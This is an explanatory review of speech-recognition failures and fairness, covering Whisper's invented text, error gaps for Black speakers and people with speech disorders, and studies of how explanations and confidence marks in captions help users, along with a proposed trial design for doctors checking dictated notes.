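"Careless Whisper", a study of OpenAI's Whisper, reports invented text for 187 of 13,140 audio segments, or 1.4%. The researchers transcribed each segment twice, and 312 of the 26,280 transcripts (1.2%) contained invented text. This is probably an undercount, because the method misses text that Whisper invented identically both times. Of the 312 transcripts, 38% contained something the researchers considered harmful, such as violence, a made-up health condition or a false website link.

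Whisper invented text for 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% from the control group. Koenecke and colleagues suggest that long pauses are one reason, since 41% of the average recording from the aphasia group contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% in the control group. But within each group, the share without detectable speech was only slightly higher in segments with invented text than in those without it (42.4% against 40.6% for aphasia, and 16.2% against 15.4% for controls).

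The regression also suggests that pauses are only part of the explanation. It estimates that the 26-point difference in pauses between the groups would raise the odds of invented text by about 28%. Having aphasia would raise the odds by another 44% at the same share of pauses, although this second estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

In December 2023, the researchers tested the 187 segments again and found invented text for only 12. Chance can't explain this drop, because 125 of the segments had produced invented text in both earlier runs. OpenAI had updated Whisper in the meantime. Systems from five other companies produced no comparable invented text on the same segments, but the comparison favours them because the researchers had chosen the segments for Whisper's failures. A fair comparison would check each system's output for invented text on all 13,140 segments.

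The problem continued after the 2023 versions. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test by Barański and colleagues in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 1.4%, which comes from interview recordings.

Invented text is especially hard to notice for people who can't hear the recording. In an Associated Press story published by Fortune (2024), Christian Vogler, a deaf researcher at Gallaudet University, said that fabrications in captions are "hidden amongst all this other text".

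### What an average word error rate hides

Invented text has little effect on average word error rate (WER). Each run of the Whisper audit produced an average of 156 transcripts with invented text. If each contained ten invented words, they would add 1,560 errors to roughly 189,000 spoken words, raising WER by 0.8 percentage points. Misspelling one word in 120 would have the same effect. WER can't be calculated for a recording with no speech, because the correct transcript has zero words.

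An average can also hide a group of speakers whom a recogniser serves badly. With two groups,

$$\mathrm{WER} = p_1 W_1 + p_2 W_2$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are each group's share of the words and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are their error rates. Suppose people with a speech disorder contribute 5,000 of the 100,000 words in a test:

| Speakers | Words | Errors, recogniser A | Errors, recogniser B |
|---|---|---|---|
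| Without a speech disorder | 95,000 | 2,850 (3%) | 1,900 (2%) |
| With a speech disorder | 5,000 | 150 (3%) | 1,100 (22%) |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 3,000 (3%) | 3,000 (3%) |

The two recognisers have the same average, but B gets more than one word in five wrong for the smaller group. If an update to B lowered the first group's error rate to 1.5% and raised the second group's to 26%, the average would improve to 2.7%, even though B would be worse for the people it already served badly. People who say less also have less weight in the average. In the Whisper audit, speakers with aphasia averaged 12 words per segment, compared with 16 for the control group.

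Separate error rates for each group would reveal differences between groups, but not which errors are dangerous. *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation* (Hussein, 2026) makes the untested proposal that certain critical failures should block deployment, however good the system's average performance is.

### Differences between groups of speakers

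In 2020, an audit by Koenecke and colleagues made racial gaps in speech recognition widely known. They tested five commercial recognisers on interviews with Black and white Americans, matched by age and gender. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. According to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*, the recognisers got at least half the words wrong in over 20% of samples from Black speakers and under 2% of samples from white speakers.

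This audit also provided some evidence about the cause. The gap was equally large for identical phrases spoken by both groups, so differences in vocabulary or grammar couldn't account for it. The researchers concluded that the acoustic models, which relate sound to speech units, were responsible. Their conclusion doesn't identify which sounds the models confused, and it is harder to apply to a recogniser like Whisper, which has no separate acoustic model.

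The 2020 error rates are too old to describe current recognisers, but the concern now extends to medicine. In *Decoding disparities*, Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024) evaluated recognisers on Black and white patients' conversations with home-care nurses. The 2025 commentary that Columbia Nursing describes also warns that the recognisers in AI scribes are less accurate for Black speakers.

Evidence on accents and speech disorders in clinical use is less direct. O'Kane and colleagues found only a minor link between accent and errors, but they tested dictation by researchers, so the result may not apply to patients in conversation. Supply Ontario asked vendors to describe how they controlled bias but did not require test results. Elsayed cites research showing that recognition is substantially worse for stuttered speech and for dysarthria, which is difficulty controlling the muscles used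 for speech. One patient with a communication disability told Healthwatch England that an AI-written note didn't match what they had meant to say. The mismatch could have come from a recognition error, a poor summary or a misunderstanding that the doctor shared.

### Answers that depend on the speaker's voice

A speech LLM could give one group of speakers worse answers even if it recognises every word. Glazer and colleagues found that Qwen2-Audio could usually identify a speaker's gender, so the voice could in principle affect the model's advice about a salary or a medical symptom. The voice should affect some answers, such as a French translation that has to agree with the speaker's gender. Auditors therefore have to decide in advance which differences are acceptable.

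To test for unwanted differences, a researcher could have many people from two groups ask the same questions in the same words, and run each recording through the model several times. A difference between the groups' answers is informative only if it exceeds the variation between speakers within a group and between repeated runs. If the difference remains among recordings the model transcribes correctly when asked, misheard words are a less likely explanation. But a model may transcribe a sentence correctly and still process it differently when answering. Concept erasure could test more directly whether the answers depend on the speaker's group, with an equally large but unrelated erasure as a control.

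### Finding the component that failed

A well-designed audit can establish who is affected and how often, at least for the recordings and software version it tested. It usually can't show which component failed. If a note names the wrong drug, an investigator with access to the whole system could narrow this down in steps:

1. Compare the transcript with the recording. If the transcript has the right drug, the summariser introduced the mistake.
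2. If the transcript is wrong, train a probe on other recordings to distinguish the two drug names from the encoder's activations, then apply it to this one. If the probe works on clear speech but fails here at every layer, either the recording was unclear or the encoder lost the distinction.
3. If the probe identifies the right drug, patch in activations from a correctly transcribed recording to find which decoder component restores the name.
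4. Apply the same patches to sentences that were already correct, and repeat the whole procedure on many errors.

The same approach could help explain why transcripts are worse for one group of speakers than another. If a probe identifies phones equally well for both groups, the decoder is the more likely source of the difference. For invented text, steering experiments by Aparin and colleagues already provide some internal evidence of this kind.

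The first step needs only the recording and the transcript, but the others need access to the model's activations, which commercial services rarely provide. Even the recording may no longer exist. Elsayed recommends keeping raw audio as briefly as feasible to protect patients' privacy, but without the audio nobody can check what the doctor said. A hospital could keep a small sample of recordings for audits, with patients' consent.

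## Surveys and user studies on which explanations help

A developer with full access to an AI scribe might trace a wrong drug name to a single decoder component. The doctor who has to sign the note needs a different kind of explanation, and may have less than a minute for it. To study these needs, researchers have asked people which explanations they want and tested whether explanations change what people do, with results that don't always agree.

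### Four people and their questions

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, treat an explanation as an answer to a question. They worked out which questions existing explanation methods can answer and sorted them into a "question bank" with nine categories. Four concern the system as a whole: its training data, its output, its performance, and how it works overall. The other five concern a single result:

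- Why this result?
- Why not a different one?
- What if the input changed?
- What would have to change to get a different result?
- What could change without affecting the result?

For speech systems, the questions might look like this:

| Person | Decision | Questions | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer investigating a wrong dose | What to repair | Why "fifty", and where did the model lose "fifteen"? | Probing and patching on many similar errors |
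| Clinician with a voice-based Parkinson's result | Whether to refer the patient | Why this result, and how often is it right for patients like this one? | Features the clinician can check by ear, and error rates for similar patients |
| Deaf person reading live captions | Whether to ask the speaker to repeat something | Is this word right, and what else could it be? | A mark on the word, or a second candidate |
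| Bank customer whose voice a security system rejects as synthetic | Whether to try again or complain | Why not accepted, and what would change the result? | The smallest change that would reverse the decision |

Feature attribution mainly answers "why" questions. The bank customer needs a counterfactual, such as "the system would have accepted a recording without the background noise". If the smallest change that would have led to acceptance were a different accent, the customer couldn't reasonably act on it but would have good grounds for a complaint. Liao and colleagues have no category for the developer's question about where the error arose, because they classified methods by the explanation a user sees and left out the model's internal workings.

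Liao and colleagues tested the bank by interviewing 20 designers and user-experience specialists who worked on AI products at IBM. The interviews produced 170 questions that users might ask, and the bank already covered 124 of them (73%). Another 22 were too specific to one product, and the remaining 24 led to five new kinds of question. The coverage is good, but the test relied on designers' knowledge of their users. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) cites only a few papers that had used the bank to study users' needs directly, including a survey of 20 people who used a bird-identification app.

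The designers also described needs that a better algorithm wouldn't meet. One who worked on a medical product said doctors cared most about not having their workflow interrupted. Another criticised systems that present their reasoning only for doctors to accept or reject, since doctors already know how to choose a treatment and want help with everything around that decision. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposes that product teams collect users' questions first and choose explanation techniques to match.

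### What counts as useful

In *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 doctors and 12 policy researchers, none of whom worked specifically on speech. All but one wanted explanations in the form of a conversation with the model, and 24 disliked having no way to tell how accurate an explanation was. The participants were unusually experienced, since they all used methods such as LIME in their work, but only 11 said they understood the technical details of LIME, and none understood those of any other method.

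Such interviews can guide a design, but people could find a conversation pleasant and persuasive without making better decisions. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates an explanation's utility from its faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation has utility if it helps people reach a goal, such as making more accurate decisions or relying on the model to the right degree.

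Relying on a model to the right degree means accepting its output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose a speech recogniser writes the correct dose in 95 of 100 notes. A doctor who signs them all lets five errors through. If an explanation prompts the doctor to replay 25 recordings, including those five, the doctor catches every error but also makes 20 unnecessary checks. An explanation that only makes the doctor more confident in the system still lets all five errors through, even if the doctor likes it.

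### Thirty studies of clinical speech, none with a test on users

The broadest evidence on medical uses comes from *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a 2026 review by Ebraheem and colleagues. They searched six databases for papers published between January 2015 and February 2025 and found 1,426 records, or 1,348 after removing duplicates. After screening titles and abstracts, they selected 187 papers for full reading, but two had been retracted and two were inaccessible. Thirty of the remaining 183 met the criteria, which required a deep-learning model that analysed recordings for a health-care purpose, an attempt to explain the model, experimental results, and peer review. The methods section describes a second reviewer who checked the initial screening, but the limitations section describes selection by one person.

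The studies covered voice disorders, Parkinson's disease, dementia, schizophrenia, depression, brain injury and several other conditions. The most common methods, used in nine studies each, were t-SNE, which draws a two-dimensional map with similar recordings close together, and ablation, which removes parts of the model or its input. Seven studies used gradients, usually to produce a heat map over a spectrogram, and four used SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features. LIME and its variants, attention, and detectors for predefined concepts such as nasal sounds appeared in two studies each.

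Clinicians can't use many of these methods to answer a question about one patient. The review classifies 16 of the 30 studies as using only global methods, which describe a model's general behaviour, although it states that local methods, which explain individual predictions, were more common. A t-SNE map might show that recordings of people with Parkinson's form a cluster, but it doesn't show why the model placed a particular patient there.

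None of the 30 studies reported a formal evaluation of its explanations by clinicians, speech-language pathologists or regulators. The review didn't count patients' participation separately. Half the studies had only technical researchers as authors, and the others didn't report user tests of their explanations either. Six studies checked their explanations against external data, and one compared the moments its model highlighted with labels from annotators who weren't clinicians. Ten relied on a qualitative comparison with earlier research, and twelve reported neither kind of check.

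Agreement with earlier research is weak support for an explanation, because researchers may accept one that matches known findings and overlook one that doesn't. The models are also doubtful. Ebraheem and colleagues assessed 25 of the studies with a standard checklist and judged the evaluation of 23 to be at high risk of bias. In six, information had leaked between the training and test data. If a model had learned to recognise the clinic's microphone instead of the disease, a doctor would learn nothing about the patient from even a perfectly faithful explanation.

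The review recommends that developers:

- involve clinicians, patients and regulators throughout the design process
- relate a model's activations to established clinical concepts
- test explanations quantitatively and with experts
- try examples, counterexamples and explanations played as sound
- use audio language models to write structured reports of relevant features
- combine objective measures, such as error detection, with ratings of clarity, trust and usability

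The last recommendation needs care because, if a single score combines all these measures, high trust ratings could hide a failure to detect errors. Reporting the measures separately would be safer.

### Explanations that people can hear

Sound is a sensible format for explanations to clinicians who assess speech, because they traditionally do so by ear, rating qualities such as roughness and breathiness, as *Overview of Automatic Speech Analysis and Technologies for Neurodegenerative Disorders* (Sheikh, Sahidullah and Kodrasi, 2025) describes. An explanation could play the two seconds of a recording that most increased the Parkinson's score, and the clinician could judge whether they contain anything abnormal. CoughLIME, which Ebraheem and colleagues cite as a model for future work, similarly turns LIME's explanations of a COVID-19 cough classifier into sound.

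Hillmann, Möller and Michael (2021), in *Towards Speech-based Interactive Post hoc Explanations in Explainable AI*, propose explaining AI decisions through spoken dialogue. A doctor could ask why a system suggested a diagnosis, and the system's tone of voice could indicate how confident it was. They report no user data, but call for experiments that compare spoken explanations with written ones, and single answers with conversations.

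An audible explanation can also mislead. If it replaces the less important parts of a word with noise, listeners may fill in the missing sounds, as people do when a cough covers part of a word. They would then hear more evidence than the explanation contains. A confident tone could mislead them too if the system's confidence is poorly calibrated.

When software flags a voice as synthetic, playing the suspicious part of the recording would help only if it made listeners better at telling real voices from fake ones. The most informative test cases would be those the detector gets wrong, because a convincing clip might persuade listeners to accept the mistake.

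### Two professionals and one depression report

Hu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *From Sparse Representations to Behavioral Insights for Multimodal Depression Assessment*, did ask professionals to look at an explanation. Their system, BehavDep, analyses a person's videos in four steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder converts the features of each video into a small number of active factors.
2. A learned projection maps these factors into the same space as text embeddings of phrases such as "long pauses" and "low eye contact".
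3. The cosine similarity between the video and each phrase becomes the score for that concept.
4. The system combines the concept scores across videos to predict whether the person is depressed.

One report gives a 60.5% probability of depression. The five concepts it lists as evidence all concern speech, and their scores range from 0.571 for slow responses to 0.494 for reduced fluency, with "long pauses" at 0.505. According to the paper, two mental health professionals independently reviewed the evidence and found that it matched the person's behaviour well.

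This is very weak evidence that the report is useful. The paper gives no rating scale, no measure of agreement between the two professionals and no comparison with another explanation. Long pauses and slow responses are common in depression, so a list taken from a different depressed person might have seemed just as suitable. Mixing real reports with swapped ones would have tested this. The study also didn't test whether the report affected any decision the professionals made. The paper's "User Study" section examines the concept scores of three people in the data, not how people use the explanations.

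The scores are also easy to misread. A clinician would probably read a score of 0.505 for "long pauses" as a measurement of pauses, but it is the similarity between two vectors. Hu and colleagues didn't report checking these scores against the actual length of the pauses, which software can measure directly. They acknowledge that the concepts are not clinically verified indicators and call for expert evaluation.

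It is also unclear whether the explanations identify what matters most to the model. Removing the audio lowered BehavDep's accuracy from 83.3% to 80.3%, while removing the video lowered it to 78.6%, even though Hu and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on sound. In another test, editing the scores for flat facial expression and reduced facial movement reversed a prediction of depression, while editing those for slow speech and long pauses left it unchanged. A clinician who thought the prediction came mostly from the voice might check the wrong evidence.

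### Marking doubtful words in captions

The best evidence on users concerns a much simpler explanation, the confidence score. Many recognisers give each word a score between 0 and 1, and a caption can mark words that score below a threshold. Readers could use the marks to see which words may be wrong, though the marks don't explain why.

Some errors matter much more to readers than others. Kafle and Huenerfauth (2017), in *Evaluating the Usability of Automatically Generated Captions*, showed 30 deaf and hard-of-hearing people pairs of captions with the same word error rate. Participants preferred the captions that scored better on the researchers' new measure, designed to predict how much each error would harm usability. A confidence threshold doesn't account for how much a word matters, so it applies equally to an uncertain "the" and an uncertain dose.

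Berke, Caulfield and Huenerfauth (2017), in *Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Perspectives on Imperfect Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested marking uncertain words in captions with deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers. In a pilot, 21 people compared 12 marking styles. Then 107 people watched simulated business meetings with ordinary captions and with captions that showed uncertain words in italics, underlined, or in bold yellow. Participants liked the idea of marking but preferred ordinary captions to all three marked versions. According to an online summary of the study, 86.4% ranked the ordinary captions first. Many found the marks distracting and believed that the marked captions contained more errors, although the error rate was the same.

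That false impression is a real drawback, but the experiment measured preferences and perceived helpfulness, not how well people understood the meeting. A distracting mark could still prevent a serious misunderstanding. The captions also had a word error rate of 23.2%, far higher than the best current recognisers, so viewers presumably saw many more marks than they would today. *Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience* (2025) compares five newer designs for marking uncertain words in classroom captions. Participants judged how clear the marks were and ranked the designs, so these results also reflect preference more than understanding.

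In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) measured performance, first testing whether confidence scores could be used to find errors. They used nine recognisers and 90 three-minute English recordings. Between 41% and 55% of the words marked for low confidence were wrong, and marking caught between 36% and 64% of the wrong words. These figures are optimistic because the researchers used the correct transcripts to choose the best threshold for each recording. Confidence scores also can't reveal words the recogniser left out, because only words in its output have scores.

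Take a transcript of 466 words, the average length in their data, and suppose that 30 of the words are wrong. At Whisper's average performance, marking would catch about 16 of them and also mark about 18 correct words. More accurate recognisers can make this problem worse. The share of marked words that are wrong, known as precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r e}{r e + f(1-e)}$$

where $e$ is the share of words that are wrong, $r$ is the share of wrong words that the system marks, and $f$ is the share of correct words that it marks. In this example, $e$ is 6.4%, $r$ is 54% and $f$ is 4%, which gives a precision of 48%. If the recogniser improved until only 2% of words were wrong, and $r$ and $f$ stayed the same, precision would fall to about 22%. Nearly four marks in five would then be false alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more errors.

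In the second part of the study, 36 hearing German speakers corrected Whisper transcripts while listening to the recordings, without being able to replay them. Each person used all three versions of the editor:

| Marking | Share of words marked | Average reduction in word error rate | Usefulness rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 47% | – |
| Balanced | About 4% | 48% | 4.1 |
| Frequent | 13–21% | 45% | 3.3 |

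The differences in error reduction were not statistically significant. With balanced marking, the odds that participants changed a word were 2.6 times as high if it was marked, so the marks attracted attention. They may have drawn attention away from unmarked errors, which would explain why overall error reduction didn't improve. Of the 16 people who commented on the marking, ten found it irritating and seven said they came to ignore it. Preferences were split almost evenly between balanced marking and no marking.

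This null result is good evidence against a large benefit in live correction, but it can't rule out a small one. It also may not apply to a doctor who can replay a doubtful phrase before signing a note. Kuhn and colleagues expect marking to be ineffective in that setting too, but didn't test it. Older experiments had mixed results. In one that they cite, marking uncertain words in voicemail transcripts slightly improved the accuracy of corrections without making people faster. In another, marking the words that were probably correct improved readers' comprehension, though other studies found no significant benefit from coloured text.

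### A trial with doctors who can replay the recording

A trial could settle the question for dictated notes by randomly assigning doctors to one of four groups. All of them would check the same notes and could replay any part of the recording. They would see:

- the transcript alone
- the transcript with low-confidence words marked
- the transcript with the same number of words marked at random
- the transcript with low-confidence words marked and the recogniser's second choice shown, such as "fifty (fifteen?)"

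The main outcome would be the share of clinically important errors that remain in the signed notes. The researchers should also count correct words that doctors changed by mistake and record the time per note. Comparing the first two groups would show whether confidence marking helps. The group with random marks would show whether any benefit comes from the confidence scores or just from a reminder to check. Doctors could rate how much they liked each version, but a high rating wouldn't count as success.

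The errors should come from a real recogniser, because errors that researchers insert by hand have no natural confidence scores. Most notes should also be free of important errors, as they would be in practice, because doctors who kept finding wrong doses would soon become unusually careful.

The number of doctors needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

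where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between doctors and $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. In the German experiment, $\sigma$ was about 15 percentage points. If doctors varied as much, detecting a drop from 50% of errors missed to 40% would take 36 doctors per group, and a drop to 45% would take 142. Important errors are rarer than errors in general, so individual results would probably vary more and the trial would need to be larger.

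In a study of voice-based diagnosis, clinicians could record a decision before seeing the model's output and again afterwards, with or without an explanation. Researchers should score these decisions against a diagnosis confirmed by later examinations, since Sheikh and colleagues note that clinicians' agreement on speech disorders can be low. A trial of captions could measure how many questions about a conversation readers answer correctly, including some that depend on a wrongly transcribed word. When an automated system rejects people, the explanation should help those wrongly rejected to overturn the decision, without encouraging hopeless appeals from the others.
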